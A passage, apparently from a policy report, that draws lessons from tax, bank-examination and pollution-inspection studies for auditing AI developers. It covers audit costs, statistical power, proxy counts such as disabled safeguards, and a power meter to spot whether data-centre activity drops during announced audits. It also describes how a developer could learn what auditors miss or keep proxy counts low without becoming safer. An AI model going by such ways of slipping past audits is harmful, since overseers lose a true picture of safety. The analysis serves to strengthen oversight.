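A face-to-face audit costs the agency about $6,400 and a mail audit about $560, so it can do 11 by mail for the price of one in person. Not counting the money the audits themselves recover, 11 early mail audits would lower later reported tax by about $2,200 over two years, while 11 late ones would raise it by about $14,000 in the first year. Nobody has explained the difference. Most people audited by mail said in a survey that they had never been audited, but that should have weakened the late audits too. The results for early mail audits suggest that a quick, shallow check of an AI developer may do harm if the developer learns from it how little the auditors notice.

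Besides taking up staff time, audits can reduce companies' investment. Bayes Business School's *Tax audits cast a lingering chill over targeted firms, study suggests* reports that firms typically reduced investment by 3.2% during a tax audit and by 4.1% in the next three years.

### How far the results apply to AI

Extra inspections achieved the most where each visit had consequences. Bank examiners rate every bank they visit, explain its weaknesses to its managers and can take action against it. In Gujarat, by contrast, most of the random visits went to plants that the regulator was unlikely to punish severely. More frequent audits of AI developers would probably achieve little if the regulator could not make a developer restore a safeguard that an audit found switched off.

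Banking is also the case most like a developer crossing a capability threshold without noticing, because examiners may alert managers to risks they had overlooked. The pollution studies are mainly about people who knew, or could easily have known, what they were doing. Rezende and Wu did not separate the benefit of learning about overlooked risks from the pressure of being watched.

Researchers could not repeat any of these studies on frontier AI developers because there are too few of them. If frequent audits halved the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 5%, a trial would need about 430 company-years with frequent audits and another 430 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With three companies in each group, that would take more than 140 years.

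Bank researchers faced a milder version of this problem. Because bank failures are rare, they studied bad loans, which are common. AI regulators could similarly count missing logs, disabled safeguards and overdue tests. These counts would help only if they predicted serious harm, and nobody yet knows whether they do. A developer could also learn to keep the counts low without becoming safer.

AI also changes faster than banking. The bank study found a benefit from examinations that came 100 days sooner, in an industry where loans take years to go bad. On the recent trend, the length of task that AI agents can complete grows by about 70% in 100 days, so audit findings about a model's abilities will quickly go out of date, as tax officials' knowledge of volatile incomes does.

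Zou's method may be easier to apply to AI audits than the result. It needed a measurement that the cities did not control, taken on days when they thought nobody was checking. A power meter outside a developer's control could provide a similar measurement for data centres, and a regulator could use it to compare computing activity during audits with activity in the weeks before and after. If activity consistently dropped during audits, the regulator would have a good reason to stop announcing the dates.
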